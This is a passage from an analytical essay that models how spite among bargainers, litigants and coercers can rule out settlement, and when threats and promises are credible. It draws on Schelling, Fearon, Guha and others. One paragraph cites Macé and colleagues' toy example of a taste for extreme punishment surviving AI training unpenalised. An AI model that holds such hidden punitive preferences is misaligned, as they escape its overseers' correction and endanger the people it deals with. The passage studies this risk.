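Heifetz and colleagues use a wedge of the same form to weigh people's utilities rather than to compare deals. If a mediator maximises a weighted sum of U_A and U_B, and both spite weights are 0.5, the sum rises with each side's material payoff only if neither party's utility counts more than twice as much as the other's. A mediator who counted A's utility three times as heavily as B's would be maximising 2.5m_A − 0.5m_B, and would welcome the destruction of B's property. Heifetz and colleagues note that the set of utility weights that avoid this problem narrows as the product of the two spite weights approaches 1.

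### Why lopsided deals drop out first

Under the ratio condition, each deal has its own breaking point. A rejects a deal once s_A reaches g_A/g_B, and B rejects it once s_B reaches g_B/g_A. In the even fight, these are the breaking points for five possible settlements:

| Share for A | A's gain | B's gain | A refuses at s_A of | B refuses at s_B of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 7 |
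| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.14 |

A selfish A would take 0.35, since a gain of 0.05 is better than nothing. But B would gain seven times as much from that deal, so even a mildly spiteful A would refuse it. At 0.50 the gains are equal, and A refuses only if it minds B's gain at least as much as it values its own.

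Whether spiteful sides accept a deal depends on how evenly it divides the gains from avoiding the fight, which may be very different from how evenly it divides the prize. If A wins 80 percent of the time and the costs are still 0.2 each, the gains are equal when A gets 0.80 of the prize. With spite weights of 0.5 on both sides, the bargaining range runs from 0.733 to 0.867, so an equal split of the prize is far outside it.

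In the ultimatum game a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so each player's gain from a deal is the amount they receive. Levine proves that a responder whose weight is below 1 will accept any demand for half the money or less, which agrees with the table. But he also found that fixed weights could not explain both the demands and the refusals in the data. To match the refusals, he needed a middle group with a weight of 3/7, who would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a $7 demand. To match the demands, the same group had to ask for $6. Yet after allowing for the chance of refusal, asking for $7 is worth $3.71 to them and asking for $6 is worth only $3.43. So the formula may predict what a spiteful party will refuse better than what it will ask for.

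People also refuse lopsided deals without being spiteful. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, gave American adults accounts of a dispute with Russia over Arctic territory and asked whether they approved of how the president handled it. The accounts varied at random in how much territory each country got, whether there was a war, and how aggressively the Russian leader spoke. Approval rose much more when the American share went from 30 to 50 percent than when it went from zero to 30 percent, and it fell when the share exceeded half. A president who wanted approval would therefore have had little reason to accept a small share or to seek more than half.

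The spite calculated here predicts the opposite above one half, because a spiteful A always wants more. An observer can therefore distinguish spite from a concern for fairness by asking how a party that rejects a bad deal feels about one equally lopsided in its own favour. A party that cares about fairness will be uneasy about that deal, while a spiteful party will be delighted. A party can also have both motives. Gottfried and Trager found that aggressive foreign rhetoric lowered approval of compromises below an even split and raised approval after a successful war by 18 percentage points. This could reflect anger at the Russian leader or, as they interpret it, a dislike of settlements that look imposed.

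### When only a few deals are available

If the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like, they can still settle when spite rules out lopsided deals, because the even ones remain. A narrower bargaining range matters much more when only a few deals are possible, because all of them may fall outside it, as Fearon noted.

Suppose the prize in the even fight is a territory made up of three equal, indivisible provinces. Two selfish parties could settle with A holding either one province or two, since 0.333 and 0.667 both lie between 0.30 and 0.70. But if A gets one province, A gains only 0.033 compared with fighting while B gains 0.367, which is 11 times as much. A therefore refuses if its weight is above 1/11, and B refuses to let A have two provinces if its own weight is above 1/11. With a weight of just 0.1 on each side, no available deal falls inside the bargaining range, even though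 the range still runs from 0.336 to 0.664, more than four-fifths of its original width.

With four provinces instead of three, the parties could take two each and would prefer that to fighting at any weights below 1. The number of deals therefore matters less than whether one of them divides the gains fairly evenly. If we know nothing about where the deals lie, we can treat them as scattered at random along the line. The chance that three deals all fall outside the range is then 22 percent for selfish parties, 39 percent if one side has a weight of 0.5, and 65 percent if both do. The chances are probably lower in real negotiations, where people look for compromises near the middle.

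In Rabin's simplest game, the proposer can either keep $18 and offer the responder $2, or split the money evenly at $10 each. A responder with a weight above 1/9 refuses the $2, and Rabin expects most people to do so. The even offer makes agreement likely. If the proposer could offer only $2, a responder with a fixed weight above 1/9 would still refuse. Rabin, however, attributes the refusal to the proposer's deliberate unfairness, so the responder might accept $2 from someone who had nothing better to offer. An analyst should use a fixed weight if they expect refusal in that case, and conditional spite if they expect acceptance.

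When too few deals are available, the usual remedy is to create intermediate ones. Fearon's examples include states buying territory, as the United States did with Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. These devices can still work between spiteful parties, but they have to divide the gains in the right ratio. In the even fight, a fair coin toss for the whole prize divides the gains equally, so both sides prefer it to fighting if their weights are below 1. If A has a weight of 1 and B is selfish, A is indifferent between the fair coin and the fight, so the parties would need a coin that favours A. Custom can also rule out these remedies. Fearon notes that in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, probably nobody thought of having the two candidates take turns as king.

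## How to find the amount of spite that rules out settlement

The amount of spite that rules out settlement varies from one dispute to another. A spite weight of 5 on one side may leave plenty of room for a deal in one dispute, while a weight of 0.06 rules out every deal in another. It depends on how much the parties can concede, and on whether they resent everything the other side has or only enjoy the losses that a fight inflicts.

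We still assume that both sides know the costs, the odds and each other's spite weights, and that they keep any agreement they make. A threshold calculated this way is the point at which no acceptable deal exists, but parties below it may still fail to find one.

### When the parties can divide the gains freely

If the two sides can divide the prize as finely as they like, and each resents the other's total payoff, the bargaining range closes when s_A s_B reaches 1, by the formula for its width. The shares of the saving that the two sides insist on, s_A/(1 + s_A) and s_B/(1 + s_B), then add up to the whole saving. If A's weight is 2 and B's is 0.4, they claim 67 and 29 percent, which leaves about 5 percent of the saving. If B's weight rises to 0.6, B claims 37.5 percent, and the two claims total about 104 percent, so no settlement can satisfy both.

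If only A is spiteful, the bargaining range never closes here, because a selfish B can give A nearly the whole saving, leaving B with almost no gain for A to resent.

When the product is exactly 1, the two sides' interests are completely opposed. Substituting s_B = 1/s_A into B's utility gives

U_B = m_B − m_A/s_A = −U_A/s_A

so anything that pleases A displeases B.

When both spite weights are above 1, the two sides again have a common interest, this time in destruction. If both have a weight of 1.5, each prefers the even fight, worth −0.15, to an equal split. If the fight costs each side 0.4 instead of 0.2, each expects a material payoff of 0.10, which is worth 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 after counting the other's payoff, so both prefer the more destructive war. Both can do better than the fight only by agreeing to do more damage.

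Spite rules out settlement only when there is a lot of it on both sides. If the two sides' weights are equal, each must be willing to give up more than a dollar to cost the other a dollar. Several of the usual models assume less spite than this. Grieco's formula keeps every state's weight below 1. Heifetz and colleagues require the product of the two weights to be below 1 when spite is about the other side's feelings, so anyone who adopts their condition has already assumed that a freely divisible dispute has a settlement.

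The same is true in *Spite in Litigation* (Mill and Stäbler, 2023), which gives both litigants the same weight, α, between 0 and 1. The litigants also choose how much to spend on the case. If each side pays its own lawyers, each spends q(1 − q)W(1 + α), where W is the sum in dispute and q is the merit of the plaintiff's case. For $10 and an evenly balanced case, two selfish litigants spend $2.50 each and two with weights of 0.5 spend $3.75 each. Because the spiteful litigants spend more, a settlement saves more, and the bargaining range narrows from $5.00 to $2.50 rather than to the $1.67 it would have reached if legal costs had stayed the same. The extra spending doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on the weights.

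Their experiment shows that people can miss a deal that exists. Participants first chose how much to spend in court, then each named the share of the prize they wanted. They went to court if the two demands added up to more than the prize. More spiteful participants asked for more, especially when their cases were weak, whereas the theory implied that more spiteful plaintiffs with weak cases would ask for less because they would hate to lose.

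### When the target cannot hand over enough

The product rule assumes that B can pass its gains on to A, which is often impossible. For example, a blackmailer can ruin a career that the victim could not sell, and an army can destroy a city whose government could not raise a tenth of the city's value in cash.

Suppose A can do harm h to B at a cost of k to itself, and B can hand over at most R, its concession limit, which is less than h. If B hands over R and A withholds the harm, A gains R and also enjoys B's loss of R, so the deal is worth (1 + s_A)R to A. Doing the harm is worth s_A h − k. A prefers to do the harm when

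s_A h − k > (1 + s_A)R

which rearranges to

s_A > (R + k)/(h − R)

Above this weight, no payment that B can make will satisfy A, even though a selfish B would gladly hand over everything it can. With k = 1 and R = 4, the threshold falls quickly as the harm grows:

| Harm to B (h) | Spite weight above which no deal is possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 |

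A still insists on s_A/(1 + s_A) of the saving. A deal saves h + k in total, but A can receive at most R + k, which is 45 percent of the saving when h is 10 and 5 percent when h is 100. The rest is B's benefit from avoiding harm, which B cannot transfer to A.

The same formula applies to the earlier case in which A wins nine times in ten and B can concede only 0.10 more than A expects to win. With R = 0.1, k = 0.2 and h = 0.2, the threshold is 3.

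For very destructive threats, a trace of spite can be enough to rule out settlement. It may also be hard to notice beforehand. In the even fight, a weight of 0.06 on one side narrows the bargaining range only from 0.40 to 0.38, so an agent with that weight would look much like a selfish one in ordinary disputes. Yet the same agent would refuse a concession of 4 if it could do harm of 100 while losing 1 itself. Macé and colleagues believe that few people have a general wish to do great harm, but this is therefore only partly reassuring. They also give a toy example of how a taste for extreme punishment might survive AI training. If agents cooperate in training because any defector would be punished endlessly, nobody defects, so the training never penalises the excessive punishment.

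Several assumptions make the threshold fall this far. One is that A loses the same amount, k, however large the harm is. If k is always a tenth of h, the threshold approaches 0.10 as the harm grows but never goes below it. Another is that the hundredth unit of harm pleases A as much as the first. If A's satisfaction levels off instead, A will accept a deal at some spite weights where the formula implies a refusal. The formula also treats B's concession as worth the same to both sides. If A values what it receives at twice what B gives up, the threshold becomes (2R + k)/(h − R), which is 1.5 for a harm of 10 but still only 0.09 for a harm of 100.

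Raising the concession limit helps much more with moderate threats than with extreme ones. Suppose B can pay in instalments, which increases R from 4 to 9. The threshold rises from 0.83 to 10 for a harm of 10, but only from 0.05 to 0.11 for a harm of 100. The threshold for the larger harm would reach 0.83 only if B could pay about 45.

If A's spite is only about damage, A gets no extra pleasure from B's payment, and the threshold is (R + k)/h. When h is 10, this lowers the threshold from 0.83 to 0.50. When h is 100, both formulas give 0.05, so we don't need to know which kind of spite A has.

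### When only a few deals are available

The destructive threat is one example of the ratio condition. If B hands over R, A's gain compared with carrying out the threat is g_A = R + k and B's is g_B = h − R, so the threshold is g_A/g_B for the best deal that A can get. When only A is spiteful, the same rule works for any list of deals. Among the deals that leave both sides materially better off than the fight, the largest ratio g_A/g_B is the weight at which settlement becomes impossible. If the parties can divide the gains freely, they can make B's gain as small as they like, so the ratio has no upper limit and no weight on spite rules out settlement.

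When both sides are spiteful, the threshold is a set of combinations. Suppose two governments can choose among three treaties. Compared with fighting, a treaty favoring B gives A a gain of 2 and B a gain of 10, a compromise gives them 4 and 5, and a treaty favoring A gives them 9 and 1. No treaty is acceptable to both if any row of this table applies:

| A's weight is above | B's weight is above |
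|---|---|
| 9 | any value |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| any value | 5 |

A weight of 0.8 makes A reject both the compromise and the treaty favoring B. A slightly spiteful B then rejects the only treaty left, because A gains nine times as much from it as B does. Without the compromise, weights just above 0.2 for A and 0.11 for B would be enough to rule out settlement, and their product is about 0.02. If only A were spiteful, ruling out settlement would take a weight of 9.

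A mediator who finds one more fairly even deal may therefore achieve more than one who slightly reduces the parties' hostility.

### When spite is only about losses in the fight

If the parties don't resent each other's share of a settlement but do enjoy each other's losses in a fight, the product rule no longer holds. A's limit in the dispute over a prize is p − c_A + s_A c_B, and B's is p + c_B − s_B c_A. The width of the range is the difference between them:

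Width = c_A(1 − s_B) + c_B(1 − s_A)

When the costs are equal, the range closes once the two spite weights add up to 2. One side's spite can now close the range by itself. If B is selfish, this happens when s_A reaches 1 + c_A/c_B, which is 2 when the costs are equal.

Guha (2016), in *Malicious Litigation*, found a threshold of the same form in a model of lawsuits. A plaintiff decides whether to sue, after which the defendant can give in, offer a settlement or defend the case. If the defendant mounts a defense, the plaintiff can still drop the suit before trial. Both sides know everything about the case and about each other's malice. These are the quantities that matter for settlement, with values for a worked example:

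| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W | Amount the plaintiff claims | $1,000 |
| p | Plaintiff's chance of winning | 0.5 |
| l | Plaintiff's cost of going to trial | $100 |
| d | Defendant's cost of mounting a defense | $100 |
| E | Loss of reputation and similar harm to the defendant from losing, in money | $100 |
| μ | Value to the plaintiff of each dollar the defendant loses | 0.5 |
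| κ | Value to the defendant of each dollar the plaintiff spends on the trial | 1.8 |

The plaintiff's malice covers everything the defendant loses, including the settlement payment itself, so a settlement of S is worth S(1 + μ) to the plaintiff. A trial is worth p[W(1 + μ) + μE] + μd − l. Setting the two equal gives the smallest settlement that the plaintiff will accept:

Minimum = pW + [μ(pE + d) − l]/(1 + μ)

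At trial, the defendant expects to lose pW + pE + d but enjoys the plaintiff's legal bill, which is worth κl. The largest settlement that the defendant will pay is therefore

Maximum = pW + pE + d − κl

Settlement fails when the minimum is above the maximum. Multiplying through by 1 + μ and collecting terms turns this into Guha's condition:

[κ(1 + μ) − 1]l > pE + d

In the example, the left side is (1.8 × 1.5 − 1) × $100 = $170 and the right side is $150, so the parties go to trial. The plaintiff will accept no less than $483, and the defendant will pay at most $470. If both were selfish, they could settle anywhere between $400 and $650.

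The condition is easier to use if we rewrite it as

κ(1 + μ) > 1 + (pE + d)/l

The right side is 2.5 in the example, so a defendant whose κ is above 2.5 will not settle even with a selfish plaintiff. If the plaintiff has μ = 1, the threshold falls to 1.25. The plaintiff's malice alone never prevents settlement in this model. The condition applies only if the plaintiff would go to trial rather than drop the case once the defendant has paid for a defense. Any plaintiff in the example would go to trial, since the expected award of $500 exceeds the cost of the trial.

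One-sided spite is enough to rule out settlement here because Guha's defendant cares about what the plaintiff spends, not what the plaintiff ends up with. Suppose κ is 3 and the plaintiff is selfish. The plaintiff expects to net $500 − $100 = $400 from a trial and would accept $400 to settle. A defendant who resented the plaintiff's total payoff would settle, because the plaintiff gets $400 either way and the defendant would pay $400 instead of losing an expected $650. Guha's defendant gets 3 × $100 = $300 of enjoyment from the plaintiff's legal bill, so the trial feels like a loss of only $350, which is better than paying $400. A lower settlement would hurt the plaintiff just as much as the legal bill does, but this defendant would not enjoy that harm.

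Which kind of spite makes settlement harder depends on the values of μ and κ. With μ = 0.5 and κ = 1.8, the product is 0.9, so the parties in the example would settle if both resented total payoffs, but they go to trial in Guha's model. With μ = 1 and κ = 1.1, the product is 1.1, so parties who resented total payoffs would not settle, but those in Guha's model can settle for between $525 and $540. Mill and Stäbler point out that spite in their model concerns final payoffs, while spite in Guha's concerns the costs that the opponent endures. Results from one model therefore may not hold in the other.

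Higher legal costs normally widen the bargaining range, because a trial wastes more. But Guha's condition implies that when κ(1 + μ) is above 1, each dollar added to the plaintiff's trial costs narrows the range. In the example, cutting those costs from $100 to $50 would make a settlement possible at between $517 and $560. A court that raises its fees to encourage settlement could therefore make bitter opponents less likely to settle.

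When settlement is ruled out, some cases are never filed. Some plaintiffs sue only because they expect a settlement, so they don't sue if they know that the defendant is too malicious to offer one. In Guha's model, malice on both sides can therefore reduce the number of suits while raising the proportion that go to trial. The most malicious plaintiffs still sue. The plaintiffs who are deterred would prefer a trial to dropping the case, but not by enough to cover the cost of filing. This group can be very small. In one of Guha's examples, it consists of plaintiffs with μ between 0.227 and 0.238.

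### When delay is satisfying in itself

In a lawsuit that lasts for months, the parties may also enjoy keeping each other waiting. *Malice in pretrial negotiations* (Guha, 2019) models a plaintiff who makes an offer in every period before a fixed trial date. Each party enjoys the other's financial losses and each additional period the other goes without a resolution. In this model, some cases never settle, and the rest settle either immediately or just before trial.

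A simplified version, in which every month is alike, shows why settlements would cluster at the start of negotiations and just before trial. Suppose negotiations cost each side $2 a month, each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's costs, and each gets $1.50 of enjoyment a month from the other's frustration. A month of delay is then worth −$2 + $1 + $1.50 = $0.50 to each. No payment today can make both better off than waiting, and because every month is alike, the same is true next month. But if the trial would cost each side $50, it is worth −$50 + $25 = −$25 to each, so they settle just before it starts. If the enjoyment from frustration were only $0.50 a month, delay would cost each side $0.50 and they would settle at once. If their weights were 1.2, the trial would be worth $10 to each and they would never settle.

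Guha found the same pattern when the parties took turns making offers, when the trial date was not fixed in advance, and when the plaintiff's victory was uncertain. She notes that it agrees with evidence on when real cases settle. That evidence does not establish malice as the cause, because lawyers may also settle late when one side has private information and learns something as the trial approaches. In *Private Information in Two-Dimensions*, Guha and Lavie (2025) cite experiments in which plaintiffs went to trial with cases worth less than they cost to pursue, and malice helped explain the decision. Those experiments support the claim that some plaintiffs value a trial beyond its financial return, but not the prediction about when cases settle.

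If there is no trial date, the threshold also depends on how patient the players are. In Guha's game of alternating proposals, if both players get a malice bonus of 0.04 for each round in which the other has nothing, and each round of delay cuts the value of future payoffs by 10 percent, never agreeing is worth 0.04/0.10 = 0.40 to each player. That is 0.80 in total, so a prize of 1 is enough to satisfy both. If each round of delay cuts the value by only 5 percent, never agreeing is worth 0.80 to each. The prize would then have to be 1.60 to satisfy both, so they leave it undivided.

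Agreement in this game requires the two bonuses to add up to less than the fraction of value lost in each round. One player's malice can be enough to prevent agreement. When the loss is 10 percent, a bonus of 0.12 in every round is worth 1.20 in total, which is more than the value of 1 being divided. Guha also tried a version in which a malicious player enjoys the other's smaller share when they agree, and this hardly changes the condition. Two players with bonuses of 0.04 each can agree as long as each round loses more than 7.7 percent of the value, compared with 8 percent in the original version.

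Patience has no such effect on players who resent only the other's share. Guha notes that they can reach agreement even when they lose almost nothing by waiting. While the prize is undivided, they have nothing to resent, but they also get no new reward from another round of delay. A player with malice about delay does get a new reward in every round, and a patient player gives those future rewards nearly full weight.

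In *Malice and patience in Rubinstein bargaining*, Guha (2019) found that highly malicious and highly patient players never agree, even if they know that the prize will disappear or go to someone else on a certain date. Adding a fine for failing to agree makes players within a certain range of patience settle, but only at the deadline. No feasible one-time fine makes infinitely patient players settle, presumably because it is a single loss against an endless series of pleasures. Guha offers this as an explanation for property disputes that are never resolved. The explanation requires the pleasure of depriving the other side to stay just as strong year after year. If the pleasure fades, its total is limited, and a large enough prize or fine could outweigh it.

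### How to choose the right threshold

To find out which threshold applies to a real dispute, we can work through the following steps.

1. List the deals that are actually available and work out g_A and g_B for each. Count only what B can really hand over, not everything that B stands to lose.
2. Ask whether each side would mind the other prospering under a peaceful agreement. A side that would mind accepts a deal only if its own gain exceeds its spite weight times the other's gain. A side that enjoys only the damage accepts if its own gain exceeds its weight times the damage that the fight would do to the other.
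3. If only one side is spiteful, look at the deal that is best for that side among those the other would accept. If even this deal fails the test in step 2, there is no settlement. If both sides are spiteful, test every deal for both of them. The shortcut s_A s_B < 1 is safe only when both resent total payoffs and can divide the gains freely.
4. Ask whether either side enjoys delay. If so, compare a settlement now with a settlement at the last possible moment and with no settlement at all.

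We may not need to know which kind of spite A has. If the harm is 10, the cost is 1 and the concession limit is 4, the kind matters only when A's spite weight is between 0.50 and 0.83. A would accept the largest concession at a weight of 0.3 and refuse it at a weight of 1, whichever kind of spite it has.

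## How to test whether a threat, and the promise to stop, can be believed

The threshold calculations so far assume that A would carry out its threat if B refused and stop if B paid. Spite makes A's threat more credible but its promise to stop less credible.

### When a threat stops being a bluff

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling described threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out either before or after the other side acts, such as a threat to ram a car that doesn't give way or to call a costly strike over a few cents in wages. Such a threat is worth making only because it might work. If it fails, a threatener who is still free to choose will back down, and a target who foresees this can ignore the threat.

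Suppose again that A can do harm h to B at a cost of k to itself, and that B has refused to pay. If A carries out the threat, its utility changes by s_A h − k. The threat is therefore credible when

s_A ≥ k/h

If A is selfish, it never meets this condition when acting lowers its own payoff. With k = 1, a weight of 0.1 is enough to make a threat of 10 units of harm credible, and 0.01 is enough for 100 units. The condition is the same whether A resents everything B has or enjoys only the damage.

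In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob start with $10,000 each. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. With a spite weight of at least 0.05, she would press it if Bob refused. But if her weight were 0.2, pressing the button would be worth $2,000 − $500 = $1,500 to her, while $1,000 from Bob would be worth only $1,200. Bob should then doubt that she means to settle for $1,000, because she would prefer the money only if he gave her more than $1,250.

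Schelling argued that a deterrent threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, as when someone threatens nuclear destruction over a small misdemeanor. If A is spiteful, a larger threat is easier to believe, as long as the harm to A from carrying it out grows more slowly than the harm to the target. Threats that hurt the threatener more than the target still require a lot of spite. Schelling mentions threatening to smash an old car with a new one. If that did $10,000 of damage to the new car and $2,000 to the old one, the driver would need a spite weight of 5.

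He also noticed that a threatener might pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept harm to himself, but he thought this option was "most readily available to the truly revengeful".

### Malicious plaintiffs with weak cases

A plaintiff with a weak case may threaten to go to trial even though the trial would cost more than it could be expected to win. In *Malicious Litigation*, Guha works out when such a plaintiff would go ahead instead of withdrawing. By that point the defendant has already paid for a defense, which pleases a malicious plaintiff equally in either case. In the notation used earlier for her model, going to trial brings the plaintiff pW in expected winnings and μp(W + E) in enjoyment of the defendant's expected loss, at a cost of l. The plaintiff litigates when

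μ > (l − pW)/(p(W + E))

This is the same test as k/h, since the numerator is the plaintiff's net cost and the denominator is the expected harm to the defendant. Suppose the claim is for 100, the chance of winning is 0.1, the trial costs the plaintiff 20, and losing would not hurt the defendant's reputation. The plaintiff's net cost is then 20 − 10 = 10 and the defendant's expected loss is 10, so the threshold is 1. If losing would also do 100 of damage to the defendant's reputation, the expected loss rises to 20 and the threshold falls to 0.5.

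Guha shows that when only the plaintiff is malicious, greater malice leads to more lawsuits and larger settlement payoffs. If a defense costs 10 and the two sides have equal bargaining power, her formulas give these settlements for the weak case above:

| Plaintiff's malice (μ) | What the plaintiff would do without a settlement | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Withdraw | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | Withdraw | 6.67 |
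| Just below 1 | Withdraw | 7.50 |
| Just above 1 | Go to trial | 12.50 |
| 2 | Go to trial | 15.00 |

A plaintiff who is bluffing about a trial still gets a settlement, because the defendant would have to spend 10 on a defense before the plaintiff withdrew. If the threat of a trial becomes credible, the defendant expects to lose another 10. The two sides have equal bargaining power, so the settlement rises by 5.

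If filing a suit costs 8, a selfish plaintiff who expects a settlement of 5 won't sue. A malicious plaintiff also enjoys the defendant's payment and, by Guha's formula, finds it worth suing if μ is above 0.3. Plaintiffs with μ between 0.3 and 1 therefore file suits they would drop if the defendant fought back.

One remedy for nuisance suits is to let the defendant ask the court to ignore any settlement, so that a plaintiff gains nothing by bluffing. Guha finds this much less effective against malicious plaintiffs. In the example, plaintiffs with μ above 0.8 would sue even if they could never get a settlement, because making the defendant spend 10 is worth more to them than the filing fee. If the court also required plaintiffs to go to trial whenever the defendant mounted a defense, the threshold would rise to 0.9.

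Schelling suggested that people could protect themselves from threats by being unreachable or visibly unable to comply. This protects B from someone who only wants money, but if A's spite weight is above k/h, A may do the harm anyway.

### Why the target may still refuse to pay

When only the plaintiff is malicious, every case filed in Guha's model settles, but the model ends as soon as the plaintiff accepts an offer, so the plaintiff can't take the money and then sue anyway. Most people who make threats outside a courtroom could take the money and still carry out the threat.

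Pauly (2025) uses a decision tree in *The Assurance Dilemma* to explain the problem. In the usual model of coercion, the coercer decides whether to punish a target that refuses, and a concession brings peace. Pauly also lets the coercer decide whether to punish after a concession. He writes that many theorists leave this out because punishing a target that has complied would harm the coercer and be unnecessary. A spiteful coercer may accept that harm in order to hurt the target.

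If B hands over R, A's utility rises by (1 + s_A)R whether or not A then does the harm. Doing the harm changes A's utility by s_A h − k, exactly as it would have after a refusal. So when A's spite is unconditional, a weight that makes the threat credible also gives A a reason to break its promise. B has no reason to pay if the weight is below k/h, because A won't carry out the threat, or if it is above k/h, because A will do the harm anyway. Unconditional spite therefore doesn't let A extract anything unless something else makes its promise believable.

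*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) reaches the same conclusion about any threatener who can't commit to carrying out a threat or to withholding it. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the victim pays nothing. If it would leave the threatener better off and the number of rounds is finite, the victim still pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat.

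An exception occurs when the payment uses up part of what Alice could destroy. If Bob pays her $5,000, her button can destroy only his other $5,000, so she needs a weight of 0.1 to want to press it. At a weight of 0.08, her threat is credible before the payment and her promise is credible afterwards. A payment of $1,000 would not be enough, because destroying the remaining $9,000 would be worth $720 to her and cost her only $500. Bob has to pay at least $3,750 to be able to trust her promise. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) mentions a legend that the Romans gave Attila all the city's gold, which made conquering the city less attractive. Schwarz and Sonin consider such cases unlikely.

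Power creates a similar problem. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that a powerful state's threats are easier to believe because it is more willing to fight, but its assurances are harder to believe because it can easily make new demands later. In 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, varying China's power and its past restraint. Greater power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, while a record of restraint made its assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both its threats and its assurances. The experiment supports the claim that targets care about assurances, but it did not test how they respond to spite.

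Historical cases also suggest that stronger threats can't replace assurances. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, describes how Iraq's leaders concluded in the 1990s that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them. In 2003 the invasion of Iraq made American threats against Libya more believable, and Muammar Qaddafi responded by asking for assurances. Both targets feared that their opponents wanted to overthrow them, which needn't involve spite. But a target that expects to be punished even if it complies has the same reason to refuse, whatever the punisher's motive.

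### Agreements that someone can enforce

If A loses F by breaking its promise, it will keep the promise as long as s_A h − k is below F. With a weight s_A of 0.5, a harm h of 10 and a cost k of 1, F must be above 4. F could be a fine, a forfeited deposit or political damage. Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), model leaders who suffer politically at home for breaking public assurances.

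A spiteful A would rather pay a fine to the state than the same amount to B. If A has to compensate B, it loses F and also resents B's gain, so the penalty is as bad for A as a fine of (1 + s_A)F. With a spite weight of 0.5, compensation above 2.67 has the same effect as a fine above 4. Compensation for the entire harm deters A no matter how spiteful A is, because A loses h + k and B ends up no worse off.

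This works only if A can pay and someone can force it to. Schelling pointed out that a company's right to be sued is valuable because it lets the company make promises that others can rely on. A contractor with no assets may lose business because it can't make such promises. A kidnapper who wants to release a prisoner has the same difficulty, because neither of them can find a way to guarantee that the prisoner won't inform on the kidnapper.

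### The three zones

When B can rely on the agreement, we can combine the threshold for a credible threat with the threshold above which no payment is enough, (R + k)/(h − R). With a cost of 1 and a concession limit of 4, A's spite weight falls into one of three zones:

| | Harm of 10 | Harm of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is empty | Below 0.1 | Below 0.01 |
| The threat is credible and B can buy it off | 0.1 to 0.83 | 0.01 to 0.052 |
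| No payment that B can make is enough | Above 0.83 | Above 0.052 |

In the middle zone, the least that A will accept is (s_A h − k)/(1 + s_A). For a harm of 10, this minimum rises from 0 when the weight s_A is 0.1 to 1.54 at 0.3, 2.67 at 0.5, and B's limit of 4 at 0.83. A may get more if it has enough bargaining power.

The same agent can be in different zones for different threats. If A has a weight of 0.06, B can ignore its threat to cause a harm of 10 but can't buy off its threat to cause a harm of 100. For a harm of 30, the middle zone runs from 0.033 to 0.19, so a deal would be possible. B therefore needs to know how much harm A can cause as well as how spiteful A is.

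If nobody can enforce the agreement and A's spite is unconditional, the middle zone disappears. A carries out every credible threat, whether or not B pays, except in cases like Alice's, where the payment itself reduces the possible harm.

### Payment in instalments and repeated dealings

B can restore part of the middle zone by paying in a way that gives A a reason to keep waiting. Shavell and Spier show that when there is no final round, ongoing payments can prevent a threatener from acting, because acting would end the payments.

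This arrangement fails if it has a fixed end date. Suppose B agrees to pay four monthly instalments. After the fourth, A has nothing left to wait for and does the harm, so B has no reason to make the fourth payment. The third payment then becomes the last, so B won't make that one either, and the same reasoning rules out the second and the first.

The lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) calculate a range for monthly payments with no end date. Let b be A's gain from carrying out the threat, v be B's loss, and δ be today's value of one unit due next month. The slides' range for each payment is (1 − δ)b to (1 − δ)v. The lower figure is slightly too small. In the slides' order of moves, A already has this month's payment when it decides whether to act, so only later payments can deter it. If each payment is y, the later payments are worth δy/(1 − δ), so the smallest payment that deters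 A is (1 − δ)b/δ.

For a spiteful A, b is s_A h − k, and each unit that B pays is worth 1 + s_A to A. If s_A is 0.3, the harm h is 10 and δ is 0.9, B has to pay at least 0.17 a month. These payments are worth 1.71 today, more than the single payment of 1.54 that would be enough if a court could enforce the agreement. *Blackmail* (2025) models a similar surcharge, a "blackmail premium" that compensates the blackmailer for not taking the money and revealing the secret anyway.

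If the whole stream can be worth at most R today, equal instalments leave only δR to come after the first payment. The weight above which no payment is enough therefore falls to

(δR + k)/(h − δR)

For a harm of 10, the middle zone now ends at 0.72 if δ is 0.9 and at 0.375 if δ is 0.5. As δ approaches zero, the upper end falls to k/h and the zone closes. Patience helps here because waiting brings A more payments, but it prevented agreement in Guha's bargaining games, where players enjoyed making each other wait.

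The formula also applies to a threat that A can repeat, such as a gang's threat to damage a shop every month, if h, k and R are monthly amounts. If the gang broke its promise, it could attack the shop every month, but it would lose the monthly payments.

Schwarz and Sonin note that some medieval cities bought peace by making annual payments to stronger neighbors. They find that such payments can keep the peace even if the payments gradually strengthen the aggressor, as long as both sides are neutral about risk. If the parties dislike risk, there may be no series of payments that keeps the peace. Even when one exists, the parties may fail to coordinate on it. If A expects no payments and B expects immediate harm, both expectations can be self-fulfilling.

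Schelling recommended starting with small bargains, so that each side could test the other's good faith while risking little. He gave the example of two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. If they take turns making small donations, neither ever has to risk more than one.

### Spite that ends when the target complies

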